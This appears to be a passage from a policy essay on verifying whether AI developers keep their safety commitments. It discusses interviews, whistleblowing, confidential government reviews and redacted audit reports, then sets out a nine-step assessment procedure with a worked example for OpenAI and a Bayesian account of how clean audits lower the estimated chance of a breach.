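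Interviews can uncover what people know but never wrote down. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that interviews and whistleblower programmes have strong precedents and are likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. They were writing mainly about agreements between governments, but much of their reasoning also applies to companies. Interviewing every member of a testing team gives each of them some protection, because being interviewed does not single anyone out. Staff also need clear rules on what they may disclose, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers showed. Interviews cannot replace tests of the controls on model weights, because few staff know how well those controls work.

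The US government's own reviews may be the hardest to use as evidence. In August 2026, leading developers agreed to a voluntary arrangement that lets them submit a model for up to 30 days of review before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government did not plan to publish the rules. The review would reportedly limit staff access to the model, which could directly affect internal deployment. But because outsiders don't know what officials looked for, they can't tell how reassuring it is when officials raise no public objection.

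Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting sensitive details by publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the board and, in some cases, regulators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A delay is sensible for a dangerous flaw, but assessors should still state in the published report that the flaw existed. Otherwise, if the company has fixed a breach, readers may think it always kept its promise.

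### A procedure for assessors

Someone who wants to judge whether a developer keeps its promises could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the exact promise, the date of the conduct in question and the version in force on that date. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, instead of forming a general view of a company.
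2. Score each kind of commitment separately. A good whistleblowing policy should not raise the score for security, and a bad chatbot rule should not settle the score for weapons testing.
3. List every check that could have found a breach, with its dates, its scope and what the investigators could see. Estimate how likely it was to succeed, as a range if necessary.
4. Record "kept" only when a check with a high chance of finding a breach has found none. If the only evidence is that nothing has leaked, record "unknown".
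5. When there is a leak, note whether it proves a breach or only makes one more likely, and what innocent explanation remains.
6. If a breach on one subject lowers the score on another, name the cause they share, such as the same executive or the same neglected team.
7. Treat a refusal to give access as evidence, but consider the reason. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses without adequate justification.
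8. Put a date on each result and review it after a new model, a serious incident or a change in the promise.
9. Never rank companies by their number of leaks.

For OpenAI, this would produce a mixed record rather than a single grade. The assessor could enter "kept" for its promise to test GPT-4o internally before release, because the company and its critics agree that the tests took place, even if they were rushed. The 20% pledge, read in its ordinary sense, would be "probably broken", with a note that usage records could settle the question. The missing monitors in July 2026 would be a "possible breach", because people still dispute whether the safety framework applied to those tests. The current security of OpenAI's model weights would be "unknown".

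Most developers would receive "unknown" far more often than OpenAI, because outsiders know less about them. Entering "kept" instead would reward secrecy and give companies less reason to accept an audit, since they would already have the best possible result. "Unknown" may still look unfair to companies that have attracted no accusations.

A verdict of "unknown" leaves the chance of a breach roughly where it was, so it is not an accusation. A developer could still object that if ten years without a leak cannot clear its name, no evidence could. That objection would be sound if silence were the only evidence available, but the developer can lower the chance of a breach by allowing a check that would probably find one if it existed.

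Suppose the chance of a breach is again 30% at the start. If an audit with a 90% chance of finding a breach finds nothing, that chance falls to about 4%. A second equally thorough audit that found nothing would reduce it to less than 0.5%, as long as the two auditors did not share the same blind spots. A narrow audit with only a 10% chance of finding a breach would reduce the original 30% only to about 28%. Critics who were just as suspicious after two thorough audits had found nothing would be ignoring the evidence.
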